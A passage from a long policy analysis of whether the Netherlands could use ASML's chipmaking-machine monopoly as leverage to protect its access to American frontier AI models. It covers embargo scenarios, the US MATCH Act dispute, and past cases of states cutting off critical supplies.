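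**Within months**, spare parts would start to run out. ASML's service contracts can cover labour and parts, and customers pay separately, by the pulse, for maintenance of the light source. No good public figure exists for how long an EUV machine stays productive without this help. About 95 per cent of the machines ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, but ASML has supported many of them throughout. Chipmakers could take parts from idle machines or do more repairs themselves. ASML has also begun repairing more parts close to its customers, which would give them some protection.

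A Dutch embargo on ASML's lithography machines would begin to affect chip factories after a year. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, more than a year passes between the delivery of a machine and the sale of chips from a new production line. If the Netherlands had imposed an embargo on 12 June and lifted it eighteen days later, when Commerce withdrew its order, it would have delayed two or three EUV machines and had almost no noticeable effect on the United States.

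### How much AI computing a halt would remove

For a rough estimate, suppose that the computing power of the AI chips sold each year would otherwise grow 2.5-fold. Part of that growth comes from better chip designs and from factories switching from phone chips to AI chips, neither of which needs new lithography machines. The rest comes from new factory capacity, assumed to grow by 25 per cent a year in a low case and 50 per cent in a high case.

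A halt in deliveries then stops capacity from growing. The pause begins a year after the halt does and lasts just as long. Growth then resumes at the old rate, but ASML never makes up the missing machines. After a six-month halt in the low case, capacity is lower by a factor of √1.25, so chipmakers sell 11 per cent less new AI computing power than they would have without the halt.

| Length of halt | Low case | High case |
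|---|---|---|
| Six months | 11% less, a delay of 6 weeks | 18% less, a delay of 12 weeks |
| Twelve months | 20% less, a delay of 3 months | 33% less, a delay of 5 months |

The delay is how long it would take to make up the shortfall at a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year. With a twelve-month halt, growth in the following year would fall from 2.5-fold to 2-fold in the low case and to about 1.7-fold in the high case. The shortfall in the world's total AI computing power would be smaller, because older chips would still be running.

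The low case is more plausible if chipmakers can take capacity away from phones and laptops, whose buyers would then bear much of the cost. The high case is more plausible if most new machines already go to making AI chips. ASML could store finished machines during the halt and ship them afterwards, which would reduce the loss in both cases.

A ban on servicing could do more damage than a ban on deliveries. If a lack of parts stopped one EUV machine in five, chip output would fall by roughly as much as it would after a year without deliveries in the low case, and the drop could come sooner. Either ban would also hurt Europe, whose data centres buy the same chips.

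### How much of ASML is American

ASML develops and builds its EUV light source in San Diego, in a division that grew out of the American company Cymer. It has another factory in Wilton, Connecticut, and sites in twelve US states. About a fifth of its research staff appear to work in the United States. ASML also needs American licences for some of its foreign employees to work with controlled US technology, and it reports that these licences have become harder to get. The early American EUV patents matter less now because those from the 1990s have expired.

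Washington has two main ways to use this dependence. It can block exports of American parts, which would leave ASML unable to finish new EUV machines once its stocks ran out. According to CEPA, a senior US official threatened this in 2019, telling Dutch diplomats that Washington had "the authority to restrict exports of those parts to the Netherlands". Washington can also use the foreign direct product rule to forbid sales of ASML machines to third countries. China is the obvious target, since it provides 29 per cent of ASML's revenue. If ASML lost China as well as the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, it would keep only about 8 per cent of its sales.

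The Dutch historian Arend Jan Boekestijn replies in *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS* (2026) that the United States would hurt itself by disrupting ASML, because Nvidia and Intel rely on chips made with its machines. This is a good argument if the Dutch embargo covers only the United States, because TSMC would still be receiving machines and Washington would not want to stop those deliveries by withholding light sources. But if the embargo already covered Taiwan and South Korea as well, Washington would have little left to lose by retaliating.

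Neither American measure can make ASML deliver a machine, because export controls can only forbid sales. Washington would have to pressure the Netherlands into ending the embargo, perhaps by using other threats. IEP@BU's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip* reports that Washington brought its support for Ukraine into the 2023 talks over ASML's sales to China.

### What the Dutch government can order

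The Dutch government can already restrict these exports. EU Regulation 2021/821 sets common rules for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, but national governments decide on the licences. ASML needs a licence to export EUV machines and certain DUV machines from the EU. In January 2025 the Netherlands added some measuring and inspection equipment to its own list of controlled goods, and in November the EU extended several of the Dutch controls to all its members.

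The permitted grounds for restricting exports are a bigger obstacle. Under the regulation, governments must consider their international commitments, their foreign and security policy, and the risk that a buyer will misuse goods or pass them on. Boekestijn, who wants Europe to use ASML as leverage, concedes that Dutch export law provides no basis for commercial retaliation. Ministers could argue that losing frontier models had weakened the country's cyber defences, making the embargo a security measure. ASML could challenge that in court, where the government would have to explain how keeping a machine from Intel made the Netherlands safer. But ASML might comply without a challenge, as Anthropic did in June.

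Blocking shipments to the United States is also difficult because most dual-use exports there are covered by a standing EU-wide authorisation, so for some goods Dutch officials may have no individual licence to refuse. The authorisation does not cover exports to Taiwan or South Korea, so the Netherlands might find it easier to block machines for TSMC than for Intel.

Parliament could pass a new law with wider grounds, preferably before any dispute. The Anti-Coercion Instrument would move the decision to Brussels, but the Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability* warns that the procedure can take nearly a year and might not apply if Washington restricted AI chips for national security reasons.

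### The arguments for and against

Boekestijn proposes a bargain in which Europe would get guaranteed access to the best American models and chips, the United States would keep its access to ASML's machines, maintenance and upgrades, and both would agree on what to sell to China. The offer includes the assurance that a deterrent needs. But Boekestijn does not mention that Commerce lifted the June order long before an embargo could have had much effect. If Washington refuses the bargain, he wants Europe to talk secretly to China about trading some ASML machines for critical minerals. That threat is weaker, because Washington could block many of those sales with its own export controls.

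At the think tank CEPA, Clara Riedenstein suggests that Europe could answer an American "kill switch" by advertising one of its own. She is right that nobody can make the most advanced AI chips without European technology, but the comparison overstates how fast Europe could act. Commerce took Fable 5 offline within hours, while a halt to ASML's deliveries would reduce chip supply a year later. ASML could match that speed only by disabling machines its customers had already bought, which would give TSMC and Samsung a strong reason to look for another supplier.

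In Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026), Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk argue more broadly that Europe should become indispensable to the chip industry instead of trying to make every kind of chip itself. They argue that Europe could then credibly threaten to retaliate, and other countries would have a commercial interest in keeping it supplied. They add that American controls on lithography sales to China work only with Dutch cooperation.

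The point about cooperation is stronger than the one about retaliation. If the Netherlands stopped cooperating on China, ASML might sell more machines, but an embargo on the United States and its partners would cost ASML most of its revenue. Poitiers and Schenk do not work out what retaliation would cost the Dutch, so they do not show that the threat to retaliate is credible.

In *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, Casteels (2026) doubts that Europe can use ASML's monopoly at all, because the company's customers are mostly in Asia and the United States, its light source comes from San Diego, and American law can restrict its sales. He also accuses Poitiers and Schenk of treating Europe and the Netherlands as one, when Washington can pressure the Dutch alone. His objections to a full embargo are persuasive. His evidence from past disputes is less persuasive,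 because it shows the United States persuading the Netherlands to stop sales to China, which is easier than forcing ASML to resume sales to Intel.

In *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond* (2026), Schenk partly agrees with Casteels about the Netherlands. He writes that the Dutch government alone makes each decision about ASML and faces the retaliation, and he wants the EU to share both. Sharing would help the Netherlands withstand retaliation. The Dutch government intervened in the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025 but suspended the intervention after China blocked exports of the company's chips, which suggests how hard it is to withstand retaliation alone.

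Joris Teer, an analyst at the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), told the Financial Times, in a remark published by the EUISS, that ASML has significant production in the United States. This weakens the claim that Europe controls the machines by itself, but it does not give the Americans control either, because ASML's San Diego site cannot make Zeiss's optics. *ASML's warning for Europe* (Blackman, 2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, thinks no region controls enough of the AI supply chain to direct it by deciding who gets chips.

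### Smaller measures

The Centre for Future Generations calls an embargo on ASML's machines a last resort that is not credible in most trade disputes. It wants the EU to prepare milder steps, such as limiting access to research programmes or restricting exports of specialised gases and components. The Netherlands could also put limited pressure on the United States through ASML.

**Slower licensing.** Dutch officials could take longer to license machines bound for the United States. A three-month delay would postpone about €1 billion of ASML's sales, and the government could end it at any time. The government could also deny that the delay was deliberate, which would reduce the risk of retaliation. But if Washington mistook the delay for ordinary bureaucracy, it would have no reason to restore access to American AI, so the Netherlands would have to explain the delay in private.

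**Export fees.** A 10 per cent charge on everything ASML sold to the United States would have come to about €410 million in 2025, or some €24 million on an average EUV machine. Intel and Micron would have to pay it on EUV machines, but they could buy DUV machines from Nikon or Canon instead. The charge would make it more expensive to build the chip factories that Washington is trying to encourage in America. The Dutch could not impose it alone, because the EU sets customs duties. Washington could also respond with a tariff.

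**Queue priority.** ASML had orders worth €38.8 billion at the end of 2025, and Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can build. If the Netherlands put American factories at the back of the queue, ASML could sell the same machines to customers in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan and lose little revenue. This makes queue priority the cheapest of these measures and perhaps the most credible threat. It would do little to slow AI, since TSMC would get more machines, but it would harm Intel and delay Washington's plans to make more advanced chips at home. The Dutch government would need legal authority to reassign production slots customers had already reserved.

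**Conditional service.** New contracts could allow ASML to suspend upgrades, and later deliveries of spare parts, for factories in any country that cut off Dutch access to frontier AI models. Washington would know the terms before any dispute. The Centre for Future Generations lists suspended maintenance among its intermediate options, but withholding parts could be harsher than stopping sales of new machines because it would reduce the output of factories already running. Suspending only upgrades would be milder, but customers in Taiwan and South Korea might still worry about losing service themselves, and could begin stockpiling parts or training their own engineers.

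## How the Netherlands has bargained over ASML, 2019 to 2026

The Netherlands has not tried any of these measures on the United States. But the two governments have argued since 2019 over which ASML machines may go to China, and the Dutch have controlled those exports throughout. If fear of what the Dutch might do with ASML ever restrained Washington, there should be signs of it in these negotiations. The test is indirect because the dispute is about sales to China, not Dutch access to AI.

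### Tightening the controls, 2019 to 2024

In 2019, under pressure from the first Trump administration, the Dutch government withheld the licence ASML needed to ship an EUV machine to China. ASML has never delivered one there (Stanciuc, *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act*, 2026). The company could still sell DUV machines to Chinese factories, and the later talks were about how many of those sales it could keep. Much of what the public knows about those talks comes from Dylan's interview study.

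In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of eleven types of US-made equipment for producing advanced chips, and then asked allies to do the same. This gave the Dutch something they had wanted, because they had long complained that American etching and deposition tools helped Chinese factories make up for their lack of EUV machines. The new rules hit the American toolmaker Lam Research hardest. Alan Estevez, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, said that allies had wanted the US to have "skin in the game" and called the controls a "down payment". But Washington may have given up little. Dylan concludes that it would not have imposed the controls unless it expected them to hold back Chinese chipmaking.

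In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that Washington could not simply impose its wishes, "because the Americans need us too". President Joe Biden raised the subject with Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the White House in January 2023. Later that month Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reached an unpublished deal with the Dutch to limit sales of immersion DUV machines, the most capable DUV type.

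The Dutch rules followed in June 2023 and required a licence for DUV machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay is the error in lining up each new layer of a chip with the one below, so lower is better. The rules covered ASML's three best DUV models, the NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i.

In September the Dutch government still issued licences that let ASML keep shipping these machines until the end of January 2024. Press reports suggest that 21 DUV machines went to China in October and 16 in November. Between 2022 and 2023, China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 to 29 per cent, and its share of immersion DUV sales rose from 26 to 45 per cent.

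The two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, so the delay was not the reward for hard bargaining that it appears to be. But they had not agreed to the surge in shipments. One former US official recalled that the Dutch commitment had somehow been "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo raised the shipments with ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November 2023. The volume of sales had surprised the Dutch government too, and in January 2024 it revoked licences for the two newest models. Dylan treats the revocation as evidence that the Dutch had little leverage. But the licences had only weeks left to run, so ASML had probably made most of the sales already.

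Washington also extended its own rules to machines built in the Netherlands. In October 2023 the Commerce Department lowered the *de minimis* threshold to zero for DUV machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres, if they were bound for factories that make advanced chips. Any American content now brought such a machine under US licensing. The rule covered the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which the Dutch had left uncontrolled. It may have helped the Dutch in one way, since they could tell Beijing that the Americans had forced them and hope to avoid Chinese retaliation.

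In September 2024 the Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for the same range of machines, and the American rule stopped applying to them. Dutch officials could again decide on the licences, but only because they had adopted Washington's limit. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department used the foreign direct product rule to control ASML machines re-exported from third countries, while direct shipments from the Netherlands stayed under Dutch licensing.

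| ASML machines | Overlay | US rule reaching Dutch-built machines | Dutch licence requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | | | 2019 |
| NXT:2000i, 2050i, 2100i | 1.50 nm or less | | June 2023 |
| NXT:1970i, 1980i | Above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nm | October 2023 | September 2024 |

ASML's Chinese business did well throughout. In 2024 China accounted for 70 per cent of its immersion DUV sales. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) puts the company's Chinese revenue over the past three years at €27 billion, or between 26 and 36 per cent of the total. Some customers were probably stockpiling ahead of the next restriction. Still, by giving way slowly the Dutch kept a very large trade going that retaliation would have put at risk.

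### What former officials said about Dutch leverage

Dylan asked whether control of ASML had given the Dutch any influence over American decisions. He chose the case because ASML is about as strong a chokepoint as a smaller country could have. If it gave the Netherlands no leverage, weaker chokepoints would be unlikely to give other countries any.

He spent a few weeks researching the talks and interviewing senior former officials from both governments who had taken part in them. He coded their answers on whether the Netherlands would have restricted DUV machines on the same timetable without American pressure, where any Dutch leverage came from, and why Washington had not used the foreign direct product rule sooner. For the last question, he recorded every reason that came up in any transcript.

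The interviews supported the view that the Dutch had acted under pressure on the timetable. One former US official said that "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to". Officials on both sides recognised that control of ASML mattered. They also credited the Dutch with a small but expert team, the personal attention of Rutte and his national security adviser Geoffrey van Leeuwen, and close coordination with ASML, which joined some calls with the Americans.

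None of this made the Americans afraid of retaliation. No former US official gave that fear as a reason for holding back the foreign direct product rule, which had been available from the start. One official called the rule a "pistol on the table", and another said that using it would have been very easy but "we just chose not to". One interviewee found it "hard to see the Dutch winning out" in a cycle of retaliation.

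They mainly cited the alliance. Biden had come to office promising to repair relations with allies, and Sullivan has said publicly that "you work with them rather than coerce them". One former official described an ideological commitment to alliances, whose benefits were real but hard to measure. Several regretted the restraint, particularly after ASML's shipments surged, and one said "if anything we should have gone faster".

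Concern for an alliance enters the calculation differently from fear of retaliation. In the inequality set out earlier, Washington holds back if p × C, the expected harm from retaliation, is greater than B, its gain from acting. The former officials seem to have put p close to zero. But they thought that coercing an ally had a cost even if the ally did nothing in return. If that cost is A, Washington holds back when

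p × C + A > B

With p near zero, deterrence depends entirely on A, and the size of A depends on how much the people in office value allies. Even under Biden, A gained the Dutch only a delay. The Commerce Department applied the zero threshold a year after its first controls and the foreign direct product rule fourteen months after that.

The interviews have limits. A few weeks of research can reach only a small number of people. All of them already knew that the Dutch had never retaliated, which may make the risk seem smaller than it did at the time. Former officials may also prefer to remember their restraint as principled. A tally of the reasons people mention can't show how much each one mattered, and it would miss retaliation if that was a minor worry nobody thought worth bringing up.

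The finding is also limited, because some officials did worry that heavy use of the foreign direct product rule would lead allies to "design out" American components, leaving the US with less influence in future. They feared how allies would respond, but that response would come from companies over several years rather than from a minister's order. This suggests that Washington worried more about an ally's ability to find other suppliers than about its ability to withhold its own products.

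The Dutch did not openly threaten to withhold machines either. Schreinemacher's remark that the Americans needed the Netherlands was a hint at most. The interviews are therefore good evidence that owning a chokepoint does not by itself deter Washington, but they can't show how Washington would have reacted to a specific threat backed by a law.

They also cover only one administration, which was unusually committed to alliances. A president who cares less about allies would have a smaller A and would be quicker to coerce them. But he might respond better to an explicit threat, because only p × C would restrain him. Dylan's post, a preview of a longer paper, does not cover the second Trump administration, when the next dispute arose.

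### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to their equipment.

Between 2022 and 2024, American officials could decide how hard to push the Dutch, and concern for the alliance made them hesitate. The MATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to act against allies once the deadline passed, even if its officials had the same concern.

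The American limits would cover more DUV models than the Dutch rules do, and would stop ASML from servicing machines that Chinese customers already own. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue this year, down from 29 per cent in 2025. Demand for AI chips has lifted its sales to record levels, so it could survive the loss more easily than two years ago.

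Dutch ministers travelled to Washington to argue against the bill in the spring and again in June. After his June talks, Sjoerdsma said that export control works best "when countries cooperate out of conviction". A few days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick was accusing ASML of getting round the existing restrictions and letting one of its most sophisticated machines reach China. ASML denied this. The June visit took place during the eighteen days when Lutnick's order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two models. In his reported remarks, Sjoerdsma discussed ASML and did not link Dutch cooperation on chip machines to access to AI.

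For months the MATCH Act looked unlikely to pass, but its prospects improved in November. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners 2026) attributes the change to new revelations about the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. These strengthened the supporters of tighter controls and weakened the influence of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had persuaded President Trump to enforce chip controls on China lightly. The supporters began trying to attach the act and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The Dutch had not provoked this effort and could have done little to prevent it.

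### The European response

The Dutch foreign ministry told Politico in mid-November that measures reaching beyond US borders were "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November Sjoerdsma went further, telling parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that opposing the bill was a matter of national interest. He objected in particular that the bill covered equipment that cannot make AI chips, according to *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026) by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

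Sjoerdsma came closest to a threat when he said that if the bill passed, the government would still try to stop it from taking effect and would tell the US administration not to enforce it. Stan (2026) reported in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* that the minister was also discussing a common response with other European governments, but he did not say in public what that response might be. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) explains that the cabinet was preparing for the bill to become law but first wanted it removed from the defence bill. The next day, ten members of the Dutch parliament submitted a motion asking the government to press the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions.

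Other EU countries quickly supported the Dutch. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed them when trade ministers met in Brussels on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany had its own reasons, since two German companies, Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf, supply ASML. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer coordination on an equal footing. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said France was worried but would wait to see what Congress decided.

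That evening, The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) described preparations in Brussels for a possible new trade confrontation. Its headline made the response sound tougher than Šefčovič's public remarks, in which he had offered Washington dialogue and named no penalty.

Two days later in Paris, the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami. Standing next to him, President Emmanuel Macron said that Europe "must show solidarity when a member state is subjected to economic pressure". Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026) noted that he did not mention the United States. No other European leader came closer to promising the Netherlands support in a dispute.

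Most of the European case against the bill relied on argument rather than threats. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, had said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese companies to build their own machines faster. The Dutch parliament made a similar point in a letter to Congress, warning that the US could undermine the technological lead it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Such arguments are meant to reduce B by persuading Congress that it would gain less than it expects. They can work even if nobody believes the Dutch will retaliate, so they have none of the credibility problems of an embargo. But they have to convince people who have heard them from ASML before and know how much ASML earns in China.

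The Netherlands also has to consider China's reaction. Reiners expects that China might punish the Netherlands if ASML stopped servicing its machines there, as a warning to other countries that side with Washington. European companies already suffered in 2025 when China restricted rare earth exports during its trade dispute with the United States. The Dutch would lose control of their own licensing if they left the US Commerce Department to impose the American limits, but if they adopted the limits themselves, they could no longer tell Beijing that they had no choice.

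### Where the bill stands

The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Congress aims to finish the bill by the end of the year. Attaching the MATCH Act to it greatly helps the act's supporters, because few members will vote against the whole bill over one provision. The Dutch news agency ANP expected a vote in mid-December and saw almost no chance that the act would be defeated while it stayed attached to the bill (carried by Dagblad010 as *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML*, 2026).

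Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of China chip bills that committee members want in the defence package. The MATCH Act is probably among them. But IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego thought the act too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. Sjoerdsma was due back in Washington that week for two days of talks.

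Reiners expects that even if the act passes, the White House will in practice have discretion over how strictly to enforce it. Because Trump has also wanted good relations with China's president, Xi Jinping, the Dutch request not to enforce the act has some chance of success. But ASML would then depend on the goodwill of each administration, since a later president could enforce the law without going back to Congress.

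### What would count as deterrence

Deterrence will have succeeded if Congress drops or softens the provisions on allies, or Commerce leaves them unused, because it expects the Dutch or the EU to retaliate. The same outcome could also come about because Congress runs out of time or Trump holds back to protect his relations with Xi. An amendment that shortened the list of machines would suggest that the Dutch had persuaded Congress through argument rather than threats, since Gallego's complaint that the act is too broad resembles Sjoerdsma's point about equipment that cannot make AI chips. Better evidence of deterrence would be lawmakers or officials citing the harm from European retaliation when they changed their minds.

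Failed deterrence is also hard to identify. It would clearly have failed if the EU had announced a specific measure and Congress had passed the act anyway. In early December the public record contained objections, appeals and talk of a common response, but no stated penalty that senators could weigh against the bill's benefits. If the act passes under those conditions, it will show that objections were not enough, but reveal little about how a definite threat would have worked. European diplomats may have been more specific in private.

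After the act passed, the Netherlands and the EU would still have 150 days to try to deter Commerce from acting. If that period runs from enactment and Trump signs the bill in the second half of December, the deadline would fall in the second half of May 2027. The Anti-Coercion Instrument can take longer than 150 days, so Brussels would have to start preparing before the law took effect. The Dutch could also adopt the American limits themselves, as they did in September 2024, to keep control of the licences. Their record since 2019 makes this the most likely outcome, although the ban on servicing would make it more costly than before.

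The Netherlands is in a stronger position in the dispute over the MATCH Act than it would be in one over access to AI. Washington benefits from the help of Dutch licensing officials in keeping ASML's machines and engineers out of Chinese factories, and the Dutch can refuse to help. But Washington only has to write to an American company to cut the Netherlands off from a frontier model. A Dutch success over the MATCH Act would therefore not show that the country could protect its access to AI, while a defeat would be a bad sign for its chances of doing so. The Dutch might find more allies in a dispute over AI, though, because a cut-off could affect every country in the EU, while the MATCH Act mainly hurts ASML and its suppliers.

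## When states have actually cut off a critical supply

Japan, Taiwan and China have all restricted exports of a critical product, or announced that they would, to pressure another government. Only China did this to the United States, and it got Washington to suspend an export control. The Dutch have never withheld ASML's machines to make Washington change a policy, so their record can't show what happens when a supplier stops deliveries.

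### Japan's chemicals and South Korea, 2019

In October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered the Japanese steelmaker Nippon Steel to compensate Koreans who had worked for it as forced labourers. Japan considered that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. On 4 July 2019 it began requiring a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three chemicals: photoresist (the light-sensitive coating used in lithography), hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (a film for flexible screens). Japan said it doubted South Korea's controls on sensitive goods and denied retaliating for the ruling.

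South Korea looked very vulnerable. According to its trade figures for early 2019, Japan supplied more than 90 per cent of its imported photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, and just under half of its imported hydrogen fluoride. Korean companies spent only a few hundred million dollars a year on the three chemicals, but chip exports worth about $127 billion in 2018 depended on them.

Even so, chip production never stopped. Samsung and SK Hynix had stockpiles, and Japan approved its first photoresist licence in August. Samsung also bought photoresist from Belgium, where the Japanese company JSR made it in a joint venture. Korean companies learned to make purer hydrogen fluoride, and by 2020 imports of it from Japan were more than 80 per cent below their 2018 level. Japanese producers permanently lost much of that business. Photoresist was harder to replace, and Japan still supplied most of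 South Korea's in 2022.

South Korea complained to the World Trade Organization, and its consumers boycotted Japanese beer and clothing. Its strongest response was to announce that it would leave a military intelligence-sharing agreement with Japan. Washington wanted to keep the agreement and pressed Seoul to stay in it. South Korea depended on the United States for its defence, so it reversed its decision in November 2019, hours before the agreement would have lapsed.

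Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean president proposed to compensate the labourers through a Korean foundation. Tokyo got an outcome it could accept, but only after almost four years and a change of government in Seoul, so the controls probably did little to bring it about.

### Taiwan's chips and South Africa, 2025

South Africa has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, which keeps a representative office in Pretoria. In 2024 South Africa told Taiwan to move the office to Johannesburg, and in July 2025 it downgraded the office to a commercial one. Taiwan blamed pressure from China. According to Tseng and Thompson's *Taiwan announces tech export rules over South Africa office dispute* (2025), Taiwan announced on 23 September that exporters would need approval to ship 47 products to South Africa, including memory chips and transistor wafers. Taiwan had never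 before used its chip industry as a weapon against a country close to China, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025).

Taiwan suspended the plan two days later, before any shipment needed a licence. The rules would have taken effect only after a 60-day notice period, and Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan suspends tech export rules after S. Africa agrees to talk* (2025) reports that the economics ministry had not yet submitted the notice that would start that period.

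The foreign ministry said that South Africa had agreed to talks, which would mean that a mild threat had worked quickly. BusinessTech's *Taiwan hits pause on South African restrictions* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg report, suggests that officials may also have reconsidered because of the effect on companies such as TSMC. The goods at stake were worth only about $4 million a year, so South Africa had little to fear from the licences themselves and may have worried more about what Taiwan would restrict next.

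The talks have not settled the dispute. In November 2026 South Africa's foreign minister told parliament that the move was not negotiable, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *南非要求“台湾代表处”迁址三年未果，双方陷僵局* (2026). The office is still in Pretoria, but more because of property law than chips. Taiwan owns the building, and South Africa's constitution limits the government's power to force it out.

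### China's rare earths and the United States, 2025 to 2026

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of these metals.

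The shortage developed within weeks. China's exports of rare-earth magnets in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed its Chicago car plant for a week. Later that month the Commerce Department sent makers of chip-design software private letters, of the kind Lutnick later sent to Anthropic, saying they now needed licences for sales to China. It withdrew these restrictions in early July under a deal in which China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports.

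A second confrontation began in September, when the Commerce Department published the Affiliates Rule. The rule extended American export restrictions from listed companies to any subsidiary they owned at least half of, which added thousands of firms, many of them Chinese. China responded by adding five more rare earths to its controls and claiming authority over foreign products made with Chinese material, much as the United States claims authority over foreign products made with American technology under its foreign direct product rule. The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, arose in the same weeks.

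| Date | Rare earths and the Affiliates Rule | Nexperia |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Commerce formally publishes the Affiliates Rule | The Dutch government intervenes |
| 4 October | | China stops exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants |
| 9 October | China announces wider controls | |
| 30 October | Trump and Xi agree a truce in South Korea | The truce covers Nexperia's exports |
| 7 November | China suspends its October controls until 10 November 2026 | |
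| 10 November | Commerce suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | |
| 19 November | | The Dutch government suspends its order |

Most of China's October rules were not due to take effect until November or December, so Washington gave way to a threat. It had good reason to believe the threat because American factories had run short of magnets only months before. China also kept the April licences in force after the truce, so it could still slow shipments without announcing anything new.

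The year-long suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end on 9 November 2026. Commerce extended it to 10 January 2027 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), filed on 5 November. Four days later China extended its own suspension of new rare earth controls to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The matching dates suggest an agreement, and China's commerce ministry linked a related concession to the latest round of trade talks with Washington. On 24 November China extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

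Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described warm words but unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. The Affiliates Rule was therefore still suspended in early December, but Commerce had not repealed it.

This is the clearest recent case of economic pressure getting Washington to lift an export control, although rare earths were not the only factor. China also offered to buy American soybeans and suspended other countermeasures, and both sides wanted relief from tariffs. The pressure did not make Washington abandon its older controls on advanced chips for China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on the truce.

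### Nexperia and the Netherlands, 2025 to 2026

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips such as diodes and transistors, which carmakers use in large numbers. It produces wafers in Hamburg and Manchester and used to send most of them to China to be cut, packaged and tested. The head of its Chinese business said about 70 per cent of shipments had come from one plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

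On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. According to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), his order let him block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia's future in Europe. The government accused Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly transferring money, assets and technology to a foreign company. Zhang also controlled Wingtech, Nexperia's Chinese owner. In separate proceedings, an Amsterdam court suspended him and placed almost all of Nexperia's shares under a trustee's management.

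The United States also influenced the dispute. Wingtech was already on Commerce's list of restricted companies, and the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang would probably have to leave before Nexperia could get an exemption. The Dutch government denied that it had acted for this reason.

China stopped exports of Nexperia's finished products on 4 October, according to Daily Sabah's *Netherlands suspends control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia*. By the end of the month, carmakers were warning of shortages and Honda had closed a factory in Mexico, according to AP's *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* (2025). Other companies made similar chips, but carmakers usually have to test a new part before using it, so they could not switch hundreds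 of parts in a few weeks.

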